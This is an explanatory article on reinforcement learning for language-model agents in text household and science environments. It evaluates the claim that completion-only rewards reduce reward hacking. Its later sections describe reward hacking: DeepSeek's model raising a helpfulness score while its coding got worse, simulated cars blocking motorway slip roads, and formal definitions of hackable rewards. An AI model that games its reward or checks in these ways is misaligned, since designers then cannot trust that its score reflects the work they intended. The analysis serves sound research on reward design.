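# Training language-model agents on task completion alone in text-based household and science environments, and the reward-hacking argument for it

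## Text environments and how a language model is trained in them

A language-model agent is a system in which a large language model, a program that continues text, repeatedly chooses an action in an environment and reads the result. Researchers can improve the agent by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts many tasks, a program gives each attempt a number called the reward, and training adjusts the model to make high-reward behaviour more likely. Much of this work uses houses and laboratories simulated entirely in text. These simulations run fast, and a program can check their exact state.

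Researchers disagree about what to reward. The simplest rule, a completion reward, gives 1 if the task is done at the end of the attempt and 0 otherwise. Fei, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing Embodied Task Planning Ability in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model on this rule alone, with no credit for intermediate steps. They argued that putting fewer human assumptions into the reward lowers the risk of reward hacking, in which an agent gains reward in ways that do not serve its designers' goals. How far this argument holds depends on what the agent can see, what the program checks and when the reward arrives.

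### Three simulated worlds

*TextWorld* (Côté, Kádár and colleagues, 2018) is the oldest of the three environments relevant here. It is a toolkit that automatically generates text adventure games like Zork, in which a player reads a description of a place and types commands such as "open mailbox". The user adjusts the difficulty by setting the number of rooms, the number of objects and the length of the quest, which is the sequence of commands that wins the game. The toolkit then builds a house and a goal, and guarantees that the game can be won. In *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025) trained models on games that ranged from two rooms, three objects and a four-step quest up to eight rooms and twelve objects. *BALROG* (2024), a collection of games for testing language models, includes three TextWorld games: Treasure Hunter, The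 Cooking Game and Coin Collector.

TextWorld stores the state of a game as a list of logical facts, for instance that the apple is in the fridge and the fridge is closed. A command removes some facts and adds others, so opening the fridge replaces "closed" with "open". The program writes the text that the player reads by filling in templates from this list.

Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *ALFWorld*, used the TextWorld engine to build household tasks from ALFRED, a benchmark in which a simulated robot follows instructions in rendered rooms. They made a text game to match each scene. In the six types of task, the agent must put an object somewhere, put two objects of the same kind somewhere, examine an object under a lamp, or clean, heat or cool an object before putting it in its place. There are 3,553 training tasks, 459 of them heating tasks, and the environment has 120 rooms.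 The 140 "seen" test tasks are set in training rooms but with objects in new positions and quantities, and the 134 "unseen" test tasks are set in rooms that do not occur in training. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) point out in *ReAct* that a single task can involve more than 50 locations and take an expert more than 50 steps. Knowing where objects are usually found, such as desk lamps on desks, therefore saves a lot of searching.

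ScienceWorld's tasks involve primary-school science rather than housework. *ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) describes ten connected locations, up to 200 types of object and 25 kinds of action, which combine into roughly 200,000 possible commands at each step, most of them meaningless. The simulator models heat flow, simple electrical circuits, chemical mixing, plant growth and inheritance. Its 30 tasks, which have 7,200 variations in total, include melting a substance, growing a plant and finding out whether a metal fork conducts electricity. The layout hardly changes between attempts. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) treats it as a fixed ten-room house in which only the locations of the relevant objects are uncertain, and finds that these vary far less than in ALFWorld. Many experiments also run ScienceWorld in an "easy" mode. In Fei and colleagues'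 main experiments, which used this mode, the agent could teleport between rooms, containers were already open and flower pots were self-watering.

Papers often call these environments "embodied", which is accurate only in a limited sense. Unlike a question-answering test, they give the agent a simulated world to act on, which keeps its own state and can reject a command. But the agent sees no images and moves no limbs. In ALFWorld, a command such as "go to" or "heat" stands for several low-level robot movements, and *StateFlow* (2024) tells its agent that it need not open the microwave or put anything inside it. The text game also allows a large pot in a small microwave. Shridhar and colleagues found that their agent, which learned in text, completed 35% of unseen tasks in text and 10% in the visual simulator, or 26% there when given perfect object recognition and navigation. That agent is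 small and old by now, but the gap is a reason to treat a high ALFWorld score as evidence about planning in words and not about robots.

### One task, turn by turn

One ALFWorld instruction is "heat some apple and put it in fridge". The game opens with a list of everything in the room that can hold an object. *SAPO* (2026) reproduces the opening of a similar task, in which the apple goes on a side table. The kitchen in that task has 29 such places, including eleven cabinets, three drawers, four stove burners, a fridge and a microwave. The opening does not give the apple's location.

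The agent then works in turns. In each turn, the model writes a thought and an action, and the environment returns an observation. The thought is added to the text that the model reads before its next output, but has no effect on the simulated world. Yao and colleagues introduced this way of interleaving reasoning and acting. In their tests, with the same large model and matched examples, the agent completed 71% of ALFWorld's unseen tasks with the best prompt that included thoughts and 45% with the best prompt that did not. Without thoughts, the agent tended to lose track of what it had already done.

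A successful attempt at the apple task might take eight turns. In its first thought, the model breaks the task into finding an apple, heating it and bringing it to the fridge. It guesses that apples are often in fridges, so it writes the action "go to fridge 1" and observes that the fridge is closed. It writes "open fridge 1" and finds an egg and a potato, but no apple. It then tries the table with "go to diningtable 1" and observes a mug, a plate and apple 1. It picks up the apple with "take apple 1 from diningtable 1". The fifth action is "go to microwave 1" and the sixth is "heat apple 1 with microwave 1", which the environment confirms. The model then returns to the fridge, which is still open, and writes "put apple 1 in/on fridge 1", and the environment replies "You won!"

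If the model had tried to heat the apple while still standing at the table, the environment would have returned "Nothing happens" without a reason, as it does for any command that fails or changes nothing. The prompt in *SAPO* helps the agent by listing every command that is valid at that moment, whereas Wang and Ammanabrolu's agents have to produce valid commands without a list.

The completion check, a program that inspects the simulated world, determines whether the agent has succeeded. In TextWorld's terms, the designers fix a set of facts, the winning conditions, and any state in which all of them hold is a win. For the apple task, the same apple must have been heated with the heating command and must be in the fridge. The result does not depend on the agent's thoughts, its route or the number of cupboards it opened. In the training setup of Fei and colleagues, the model can also end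 an attempt with the action "done", but the reward depends on the state of the world, not on that action.

An agent's thoughts and its success can be loosely connected, as a real log in *Tracking the Moving Frontier* (2026) shows. The agent opens the microwave and finds the apple already inside. It reasons that its task is to put the apple in the microwave, so it must take the apple out and put it back in. It takes the apple out and gives the heating command, which works. It then describes the apple as "cooled" and in the microwave, though it is still holding it. This confusion would not affect a completion reward, provided the apple ended up hot and in the fridge.

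### From attempts to a better policy

The agent does not know at the start where the apple is, although the simulator stores its location. Researchers call this partial observability, and they model such tasks as partially observable Markov decision processes, which have a hidden state, actions that change it, and observations that reveal part of it. The latest observation is therefore rarely enough to act on. For example, when the agent arrives at the fridge with the apple in hand, the observation lists what is in the fridge but does not mention whether the apple is hot, so the agent has to rely on its record of earlier steps.

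The full record of an attempt, from the instruction to the last observation, is the trajectory. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing its next output given the trajectory so far, and here the policy is the language model itself. If $q$ is the instruction, $o_t$ the observation at turn $t$ and $m_t$ the thought and action that the model writes in reply, then the policy $\pi_\theta$ gives a probability to every possible reply:

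$$m_t \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid q, o_0, m_0, o_1, \ldots, m_{t-1}, o_t)$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training changes. The model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words), so the probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

The return is the sum of the rewards in an attempt, usually weighted by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 so that later rewards count for less: $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. Under a completion reward, only one term of the sum can be nonzero. With $\gamma = 1$, the return is 1 for success and 0 for failure, however long the agent took. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a success at $t = 10$ is worth about 0.60 and one at $t = 20$ about 0.36, so discounting favors faster success.

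Training also needs a baseline for comparison, since a return of 1 is unremarkable on a task that the agent nearly always completes. The advantage measures how much better an attempt or action did than that baseline. *Divide and Conquer* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines it in a common way, as the expected return after taking a particular action in a situation minus the expected return from the situation itself. When the reward is for completion and there is no discount, both quantities are chances of success. If an agent holding the apple at the microwave succeeds in 60% of cases overall, and in 80% after it gives the heating command, the advantage of that command is 0.2. Fei and colleagues do not estimate these quantities and instead compare whole attempts at the same task with one another.

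After the model makes a batch of attempts, a policy-gradient method updates its parameters to make outputs with a positive advantage more probable and outputs with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Common versions also clip the update to limit how far a single batch can change any output's probability. For tasks of many turns, Wang and Ammanabrolu attach the reward for a turn to the last token of the action, and they exclude the environment's text from the update because the model did not generate it. If the only reward in the apple task comes at the end, the training method has to work out which of the eight turns caused the success, which is known as the problem of credit assignment.

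Most setups add a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Fei and colleagues subtract $\beta D_{KL}[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{ref}]$ from the quantity that training maximises. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{KL}$, measures how differently the current model and a frozen reference model distribute probability over possible outputs, and is zero when the two distributions are identical. The weight $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is separate from the task reward and is calculated without regard to whether the apple reaches the fridge.

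The starting model also matters because an agent can learn from a completion reward only if it sometimes completes the task. Shridhar and colleagues first tried to train their agent by reinforcement learning with a reward for completing the goal, but it made no meaningful progress. The agent had to compose commands token by token, and they estimated the chance of randomly producing a valid ten-token command at about 7 in $10^{44}$. They trained it to imitate an expert program instead. A pretrained language model can already write plausible commands. Before any reinforcement learning, the smallest model in Wang and Ammanabrolu's experiments won about one in six of the easiest TextWorld games.

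### When the reward arrives and what it pays for

An outcome reward arrives only at the end of an attempt. The completion reward is an outcome reward with only two values, while a graded outcome reward can also take values in between for partial success. A dense reward arrives at many turns within the attempt. *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction, calling a reward sparse if it is non-zero only in the final state and dense if it can be non-zero earlier. Reward shaping means adding rewards to the original one to steer learning.

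The three environments differ in what they supply.

| Environment | Completion reward | Graded outcome reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextWorld | The default: a positive reward on reaching a winning state | None as standard | Optional: positive if a command shortens the remaining winning sequence, negative if it lengthens it |
| ALFWorld | The game is won or not won | The share of goal conditions met, originally a measure for evaluation | None as standard |
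| ScienceWorld | Available by counting only a full score as success | The score at the end, between 0 and 1 | Each rise in the score during the attempt |

ALFWorld's graded measure splits a task into conditions and scores the fraction met. Shridhar and colleagues use the example of putting a hot potato on a countertop. The task of putting a hot apple in the fridge divides the same way into three conditions: heating some object, putting an apple in the fridge, and putting a heated apple in the fridge. An agent that puts a cold apple in the fridge earns a third. One that heats a potato and then puts a cold apple in the fridge earns two thirds, which overstates its progress because the apple is still cold.

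ScienceWorld gives partial credit. Each task has between 2 and 15 optional subgoals, such as turning on the stove, which Wang and colleagues added "to reduce reward sparsity" and to nudge agents towards standard solutions. In their fork example, the score rises through 0.5 and 0.7, then reaches 1.0 when the agent puts the fork in the correct answer box. The score can serve as a dense reward if the agent receives each increase as it happens, or as a graded outcome reward if the agent receives only the total at the end. Without a discount, both add up to the same return, so the choice affects how easily the agent can tell which turn earned the credit, but not what it earns credit for.

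TextWorld lets researchers directly vary how often the agent is rewarded. In one set of its games, Wang and Ammanabrolu compared rewarding only completion, which gave one reward per 10.22 steps on average, with built-in schemes that gave one every 2.89 and every 1.17 steps.

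## Training on completion alone: method, results and argument

Fei and colleagues trained Embodied Planner-R1 on completion rewards, without expert demonstrations, starting from the instruction-tuned model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The only version of their paper dates from June 2025, and the project's code release, OpenMOSS's *Embodied-Planner-R1* (2025), links to it. The release contains two models, one for ALFWorld and one for ScienceWorld, so the results are about learning within each environment and are no evidence of transfer between them.

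### The training loop

A training step begins with 128 tasks. For each task, the program makes five copies of the environment in the same starting state, and the current model attempts the task once in each copy. In the apple task, the apple lies on the same table in all five kitchens. The attempts differ only because the model samples its words at random, so one attempt may begin at the fridge and another at the cabinets.

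An attempt lasts at most 30 turns, or fewer if the agent gives the "done" action, and the completion check then determines the reward.

Fei and colleagues leave out two terms often included in the reward for this kind of training: a format reward for laying out the reply correctly and a length penalty. Format and length still affect the result indirectly. The program has to find an action in the reply, so a model that abandons the required layout cannot act. An agent that wanders for 30 turns without completing the task scores 0, the same as one that never moves.

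Each training step yields 640 attempts. The published curves cover about 100 steps in ALFWorld and 350 in ScienceWorld, or roughly 64,000 and 224,000 attempts. The team trained on eight A100 graphics processors and lists the computation required among the method's limitations.

The reward contains few human assumptions, but the prompt includes some of the guidance that other designers would put into the reward. The ALFWorld prompt lists 14 kinds of action with their syntax. It also states that "Nothing happens" means an invalid action, that the agent can hold only one object, and that it must not guess the environment's reply. The ScienceWorld prompt lists the ten rooms and includes a warning that misusing the "focus on" command ends the attempt. Fei and colleagues write that learning depends on the first successes, which such instructions make much more likely.

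### Comparing five attempts at the same task

The group-normalised advantage of attempt $i$ is its reward minus the mean reward of the group, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_5)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_5)}$$

Suppose two of the five attempts put the hot apple in the fridge. The mean reward is then 0.4, and the standard deviation is about 0.49. Each success therefore has an advantage of $(1 - 0.4)/0.49 \approx +1.22$, and each failure has an advantage of $(0 - 0.4)/0.49 \approx -0.82$.

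| Successes out of 5 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.00 | −0.50 |
| 2 | +1.22 | −0.82 |
| 3 | +0.82 | −1.22 |
| 4 | +0.50 | −2.00 |
| 5 | 0 | – |

A success counts for more when it is the only one in its group, so the update pushes hardest towards whatever the agent has only just managed to do. If all five attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no signal, which is a serious obstacle on hard tasks. If all five succeed, the group also provides no signal, but the agent has little left to learn on that task.

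Every turn in an attempt receives the same advantage. If the agent opened seven empty cabinets before it found the apple and then succeeded, training reinforces opening those cabinets along with the heating command. The method relies on averaging over thousands of groups to correct this. Useless turns appear in both failures and successes, so their advantages tend to cancel, whereas heating the apple appears in every success.

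The method also clips each update. Let $\rho$ be the probability of an output under the new parameters divided by its probability under the model that made the attempts. For each output, training maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta D_{KL}$$

where "clip" cuts $\rho$ off at the two limits. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, for example, an output from a successful attempt earns nothing further once it has become 20% more probable, and an output from a failed attempt once it has become 20% less probable. The last term is the drift penalty.

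Fei and colleagues' version, Interactive Policy Optimization, closely follows Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train the reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second model to predict the return from each point in an attempt. DeepSeek's researchers found that this second model required a lot of computation, and argued that predicting a final outcome from a partial response is inherently difficult. GRPO replaces the second model's predictions with the mean reward from a group of attempts at the same task.

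Dividing by the standard deviation can give a small bonus as much influence as the completion reward. If designers added 0.1 for correct format and all five attempts followed it, the bonus would raise the mean by 0.1 and cancel out. But if all five failed the task and only one followed the format, the rewards would be 0.1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, and the well-formatted failure would have an advantage of +2.00, the same as if it had been the only attempt to complete the task. Making the bonus smaller does not help, because the division scales it back up. The effect is useful if bad formatting is what keeps the agent from succeeding. Otherwise, the bonus has the most influence on tasks the agent cannot yet do, where no attempt earns the completion reward.

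### Results and baselines

Training raised the average score in both environments by more than 55 percentage points.

| | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld (easy mode) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted without further training | 31.05 | 22.05 |
| Embodied Planner-R1 | 97.78 | 79.92 |

The ALFWorld figure averages the seen and unseen test sets and corresponds to 139 of 140 seen tasks and 129 of 134 unseen ones. The gain was largest on the hardest type of task, which requires two objects of the same kind. Embodied Planner-R1 completed all of the unseen tasks of this type, compared with 17.6% for the untrained model.

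The main baselines learn by imitation. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce expert trajectories, and exploration-based trajectory optimisation (ETO) then contrasts the agent's failed attempts with successful ones. ETO completed 47% of the unseen two-object tasks. On ScienceWorld, Fei and colleagues compare their score of 79.92 with ETO's 56.20, although plain supervised fine-tuning did better than ETO, at 62.26. Their appendix also lists stronger competitors. QLASS, a search-based method, scored 70.9 on ScienceWorld, and CoPS, which shares experience between tasks, scored 94.0 on ALFWorld. The lead over the best competitor is about nine points on ScienceWorld and four on ALFWorld, so the "large margin" claimed in the abstract holds only against weaker methods.

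These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the reward. Unlike the imitation methods, Embodied Planner-R1 collects fresh attempts throughout training, and that alone could explain much of its lead. Fresh attempts show the agent the consequences of its own mistakes, which expert demonstrations do not.

The prompted baselines are out of date. Fei and colleagues concluded from them that language models without special training have significant deficiencies in interactive planning. In *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), the newer model Qwen3 completed 61% of 134 ALFWorld tasks with the plain thought-and-action prompt. With GiG, a method that organises the agent's observations into a graph, Qwen3 and DeepSeek each reached 97% and Gemini 91%. An agent can therefore now match Embodied Planner-R1's 96% on unseen tasks without reinforcement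 learning on ALFWorld. Completion training brings a seven-billion-parameter model to that level without the graph.

Researchers still use both environments. The ALFWorld prompt in *AdaStep* (October 2026) lists every command valid at the current turn. Fei and colleagues' agent has to work out which objects and places its 14 kinds of action apply to, so scores from the two setups are not directly comparable.

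Training also made the agent more efficient. In ScienceWorld, an average attempt fell from about 20 turns to 12.5, and invalid actions almost disappeared after the first 50 training steps. The agent also wrote less per attempt, about 500 tokens instead of 900. Text per turn fell only from around 45 tokens to 40, so the reduction came mainly from fewer turns rather than shorter thoughts. DeepSeek's model, by contrast, wrote increasingly long answers as it improved at mathematics. Fei and colleagues infer that interactive tasks favour efficient action over lengthy deliberation. Their reward has no term for speed, but the limit of 30 turns probably encourages it, since an agent that wastes turns on rejected commands is more likely to reach the limit before finishing the task.

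### Problems with the published numbers

The abstract gives the drop in unseen environments as 3.66 points. A later table gives 3.33, which is the unweighted mean over ALFWorld's six task types. The main results imply drops of 3.02 for ALFWorld and 7.48 for ScienceWorld. The three smaller figures differ by less than a single test task adds to the score, so the choice among them hardly matters. The abstract omits the ScienceWorld drop, which is more than twice as large as any of these.

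Nearly all of that drop comes from the tasks about matter, such as melting a substance. Embodied Planner-R1 completed about 63% of the seen versions of these tasks and 36% of the unseen ones, while its results in the other five subjects changed by two points or less. ETO completed 31% of the unseen matter tasks, so the advantage of completion training there was only five points.

The meaning of "unseen" in ScienceWorld is also unclear. Fei and colleagues describe the unseen tasks as set in entirely new rooms, the same wording they use for ALFWorld. But ScienceWorld has the same ten rooms in every attempt, so the unseen tasks are more likely to be new variations in those rooms, with different substances or objects.

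The ScienceWorld score of 79.92% is also ambiguous, because Fei and colleagues call it both a completion rate and a cumulative reward. A completion rate of 79.92% would mean the agent finished about four tasks in five. A cumulative reward includes partial credit for subgoals, so the share of finished tasks could be well below 79.92%.

The ScienceWorld score also comes from the easy mode. The team also trained a model in the normal mode, which lacks the easy mode's aids. It took nearly 100 training steps to reach a reward of 0.6, against about 50 in the easy mode, and levelled off at about 0.82 instead of 0.88. Completion training evidently copes with the additional steps the normal mode requires. However, these are rewards on training tasks, and the paper has no test score for the normal mode.

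The most important gap in the argument about reward hacking is the lack of a comparison with other rewards. Fei and colleagues write of "preventing reward hacking" in the introduction, but in the method section they claim only to lower the risk. They report no run with a format reward or a dense reward, so both claims are untested. A suitable experiment would train the same model on the same tasks with ScienceWorld's subgoal credit added, then count both the completed tasks and the attempts that earned credit without finishing. The published results show that a completion reward is enough to train a strong ALFWorld agent, but not whether a richer reward would have produced a worse one.

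### The precedent in DeepSeek-R1

The idea of rewarding only what a program can verify came to this field largely through DeepSeek. Its researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero on problems in mathematics, coding and logic, giving it 16 attempts at each. They skipped the usual stage of imitating human solutions because they suspected that human reasoning patterns might limit what the model would explore. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) thought that almost all of that year's reinforcement learning for language models might have drawn on this work.

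DeepSeek's reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to placing the reasoning between designated tags. Fei and colleagues removed the reward for formatting and extended the approach from single answers to multi-turn tasks. Other planners were trained on more than completion. In *RoboGPT-R1* (2025), the reward is 0.2 times a format score plus 0.8 times a measure of how closely the agent's plan follows a reference plan, including the order of its actions. An agent that reached the goal by a different route could lose most of this reward but would receive a completion reward in full.

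DeepSeek's researchers declined to use scores from a trained neural network as rewards for reasoning tasks because they had seen models exploit such scores. The supplement to the version in *Nature*, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), describes a model they trained against a network that rated helpfulness. Over roughly 700 training steps, the rating rose while the model's performance on competitive programming fell. They also wrote that a process reward model, a trained model that scores intermediate steps, "inevitably leads to reward hacking".

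The word "inevitably" is too strong, at least if hacking means that training fails. Fei and colleagues' appendix lists AgentPRM, an agent trained with a process reward model, at 91.0 on ALFWorld, which is below their own result but far above the untrained model's.

DeepSeek's objection does not extend to extra rewards that a fixed rule calculates, and the company used several. When its model began to mix Chinese and English in its reasoning, the researchers added a reward for the proportion of words in the target language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward kept the language consistent, left mathematical performance about the same and slightly lowered coding performance. The researchers kept it because people prefer output they can read, and they reported no gaming of it. ScienceWorld also uses a fixed rule to give credit for subgoals, so DeepSeek's trouble with trained scorers is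 only indirect evidence against that credit.

### The argument in four premises

Put in order, the case for rewarding completion and nothing else runs as follows:

1. Completing the task is what people want from the agent.
2. Any added reward is a proxy reward, and training will find ways to collect it that do not help with the task.
3. A pretrained model completes tasks often enough to learn from completion alone.
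4. An agent trained in this way comes to understand its environment and does not merely learn to score well.

The objection to proxy rewards holds only if the completion reward is not itself a proxy. If the completion check accepts outcomes that people would reject, the agent has as much incentive to exploit the check as to exploit a bonus. ALFWorld is a favourable case because the agent cannot earn the reward just by writing that it has finished, but the check still covers only the conditions its designers specified. DeepSeek's researchers make the general point that pure reinforcement learning depends on a reliable reward signal, which is hard to build for tasks such as writing.

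The evidence so far shows that some added rewards lead to reward hacking, but not that all of them do. DeepSeek had this problem with its helpfulness reward but not with its language reward. The difference may be how easily a model can raise its score without doing what the designers intended. That is hard with a reward for writing in the right language, but a network that rates helpfulness has flaws nobody has identified. A cautious designer could still argue for avoiding added rewards because no one can tell in advance which are safe. This supports the claim that completion rewards lower the risk of reward hacking, but not that they prevent it.

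Whether a model succeeds often enough to learn depends on how well it suits the task. DeepSeek's researchers first tried reinforcement learning on a seven-billion-parameter model and a somewhat larger one, and neither made meaningful progress on the AIME. A later experiment succeeded with a different seven-billion-parameter model that specialised in mathematics. Fei and colleagues' model could already complete some household tasks at the start, with a success rate of 31%.

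An average success rate can hide tasks that the model almost never completes. With prompting alone, Qwen2.5-7B completed about 90% of ScienceWorld's chemistry tasks and none of its classification tasks. After training, it completed about 95% of the classification tasks. The agent may have occasionally succeeded by chance during its many thousands of attempts, skills from other subjects may have carried over, or the detailed prompt may have helped it complete its first few tasks. The published results don't rule out any of these explanations, and each implies a different limit on how hard a task can be before completion rewards stop working.

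Fei and colleagues base the claim about understanding on three observations. The agent performs well in unseen rooms, stops giving invalid commands, and has learned where objects are likely to be. They tested the last of these with CDs, which in ALFWorld are often on dining tables, although one might expect them in drawers or on shelves. Told to put a CD on a side table, both Embodied Planner-R1 and a model trained by imitation went to the dining table first, but only Embodied Planner-R1 gave the likely location of CDs as its reason. When the task was changed to ask where a CD was most likely to be, Embodied Planner-R1 again named the dining table, while the imitation model went to a side table.

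This is one object in one pair of examples, but it does suggest that the agent had learned a regularity from its own attempts and could use it when the question changed. Saying that the agent understands the environment is a stronger claim. The agent has learned where the makers of ALFWorld tend to put CDs and which commands the program accepts. Both stay the same in the unseen rooms, so we would expect a high score there from either an agent that understands how to search a house or one that has learned the patterns of this simulator. Moving the CDs to the drawers and rewording the commands would help distinguish the two.

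## What reward hacking means when a task takes many turns

Testing the claim that agents will game any added reward requires a definition that separates gaming a reward from simply doing badly.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gave an informal account of reward hacking that later definitions build on. A reward is a designer's attempt to write down what they want, and an agent hacks it by finding a solution that is valid in some literal sense but does not meet the designer's intent. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can earn the reward by closing its eyes instead of cleaning.

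They argued that such failures have general causes beyond careless design. One is that designers often have to reward what the agent perceives, because they have no better measure of the world. ALFWorld's completion check avoids this problem, since an agent gains nothing by not looking in the fridge. Another cause is that a measure may track success only until an agent optimises it. A cleaning robot normally uses more bleach when it cleans more, but one rewarded for using bleach could pour it down the drain.

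### Comparing two policies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this idea into mathematics. Their definition needs two rewards: the proxy reward, which training optimises, and the true reward, which expresses what the designers want. Let $J(\pi)$ be the return that policy $\pi$ earns on average. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

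$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi).$$

The rewards are hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return, and unhackable otherwise. A change that raises the proxy return but leaves the true return the same does not make them hackable.

A proxy reward can sometimes safely omit part of the true reward. Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to its owner. If the proxy covers only the attic and the bedroom, a set of rooms with a higher proxy reward than another set never has a lower true reward. If the proxy covers only the attic, the robot earns more for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the two rooms.

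This example assumes that the robot always cleans the same rooms. A language model's policy is a set of probabilities, and the result for such policies is much stricter. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all these policies, two rewards are unhackable only if one is constant or both rank every policy in the same order. Their abstract mentions only the constant case.

In the apple task, for example, suppose that people value a hot apple in the fridge at 1, a cold apple in the fridge at 0.5 and anything else at 0. The proxy is the completion reward.

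| Policy | Completion return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Always puts a hot apple in the fridge | 1 | 1 |
| Always puts a cold apple in the fridge | 0 | 0.5 |
| Never moves | 0 | 0 |
| Succeeds a quarter of the time, otherwise never moves | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The completion reward never reverses the true order of the first three policies, but it does reverse the order of the cold-apple policy and the fourth policy. Switching from the cold-apple policy to the fourth raises the completion return from 0 to 0.25 and lowers the true return from 0.5 to 0.25.

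The general proof works in the same way. An agent that follows the best policy with some probability, and the worst policy otherwise, can reach any return in between. Every other policy therefore has the same return as some mixture of the two. The cold-apple policy matches the mixture with a 0% chance of success under the completion reward, and the mixture with a 50% chance under the true reward. Any mixture between those two has a higher completion return than the cold-apple policy but a lower true return. To rule this out, both rewards must match every policy to the same mixture, which means they rank all policies identically.

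This proof requires an agent that can pick a plan at random and stick to it. A language model can do this because it reads its own earlier thoughts. Skalse and colleagues also proved the result for agents that respond only to the current state. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a geometric explanation for that case. The rewards are hackable if some small change to the policy raises one return while lowering the other. Policy-gradient training consists of many small changes to the policy.

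The theorem still holds when we consider only policies whose return is within any fixed margin of the best. There can be exceptions when the list of policies is finite, such as the robot paid for two rooms out of three.

The theorem is weak evidence for completion rewards because it applies to them as much as to dense rewards. It also shows only that a harmful change exists, not that training will find it. Similarly, Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" because it counts behaviour with a low proxy return and a high true return, even if no agent would ever discover it. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes.

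### Comparing with the starting policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, wanted a definition that would pick out the cases people actually worry about. They start from a base policy, such as typical human behaviour or the model before training. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns a lower true return than the base policy:

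$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi_{\text{base}}).$$

One of their tests used a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward was for shorter commutes, and the proxy was for higher average speed. The two go together when people drive normally, but the trained cars blocked the slip roads onto the motorway. Traffic already on it sped up, while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. The true return fell from about −2,300 under human-like driving to −57,000. Optimising the proxy without restraint also did worse than the base policy in the other four environments they tested.

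This definition classifies many ordinary cases differently. Fei and colleagues' untrained model completed 31% of ALFWorld tasks. Suppose training it with a bonus for picking things up produced an agent that wasted many turns collecting the bonus but completed 60%. Laidlaw and colleagues would not call this hacking, because the agent improved, but they would if it completed only 20%. Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, the rewards are hackable in both cases, provided that some policy collects fewer bonuses and completes more tasks.

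Whether the 60% agent counts as hacking depends on the choice of base policy. Fei and colleagues reached about 80% by supervised fine-tuning, and the agent would be hacking if measured against that model.

Laidlaw and colleagues also found that small changes in an agent's actions can add up to serious harm over a long task. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a trained policy gave only slightly less insulin at each step than the base policy, but patients' glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. A penalty on changes in the agent's actions can miss this. They proved that almost no such penalty can guarantee an improvement in the true return, and recommended penalising changes in how often the agent reaches each situation. In the diabetes simulation, the best action penalties prevented the worst harm but left patients no better off than the base policy did, whereas penalties on the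 situations reached improved their health. Fei and colleagues' drift penalty compares output probabilities, so it offers no general guarantee against hacking over 30 turns.

### Failures that resemble reward hacking

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists goal misgeneralisation and reward tampering among the synonyms of reward hacking and terms closely related to it. The differences matter here because a completion reward prevents only some of these failures.

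An incompetent agent, such as one that never finds the apple, does badly on both rewards and has not exploited anything. Researchers do not always make this distinction. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) placed language models in small grid worlds with a visible reward and a hidden one that measures what the designers want. In a boat race, Qwen3-235B-Instruct earned a hidden reward of −9 when it was not told to complete laps. Çağatan and Zhao call this "a clear exploit", but the visible reward was also poor, at −20 out of a possible 50 or so. When they told the model to complete laps, the hidden reward rose to 22 and the visible one to 7, so the earlier result looks more like a misunderstanding of the task than hacking.

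Goal misgeneralisation can occur even when the reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines it as competently pursuing an undesired goal that led to good performance in training but leads to bad performance in new situations. In an experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent was rewarded only for collecting a coin, which was usually at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. It still ran and jumped well, and *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) contrasts this with an agent whose skills fail in unfamiliar surroundings.

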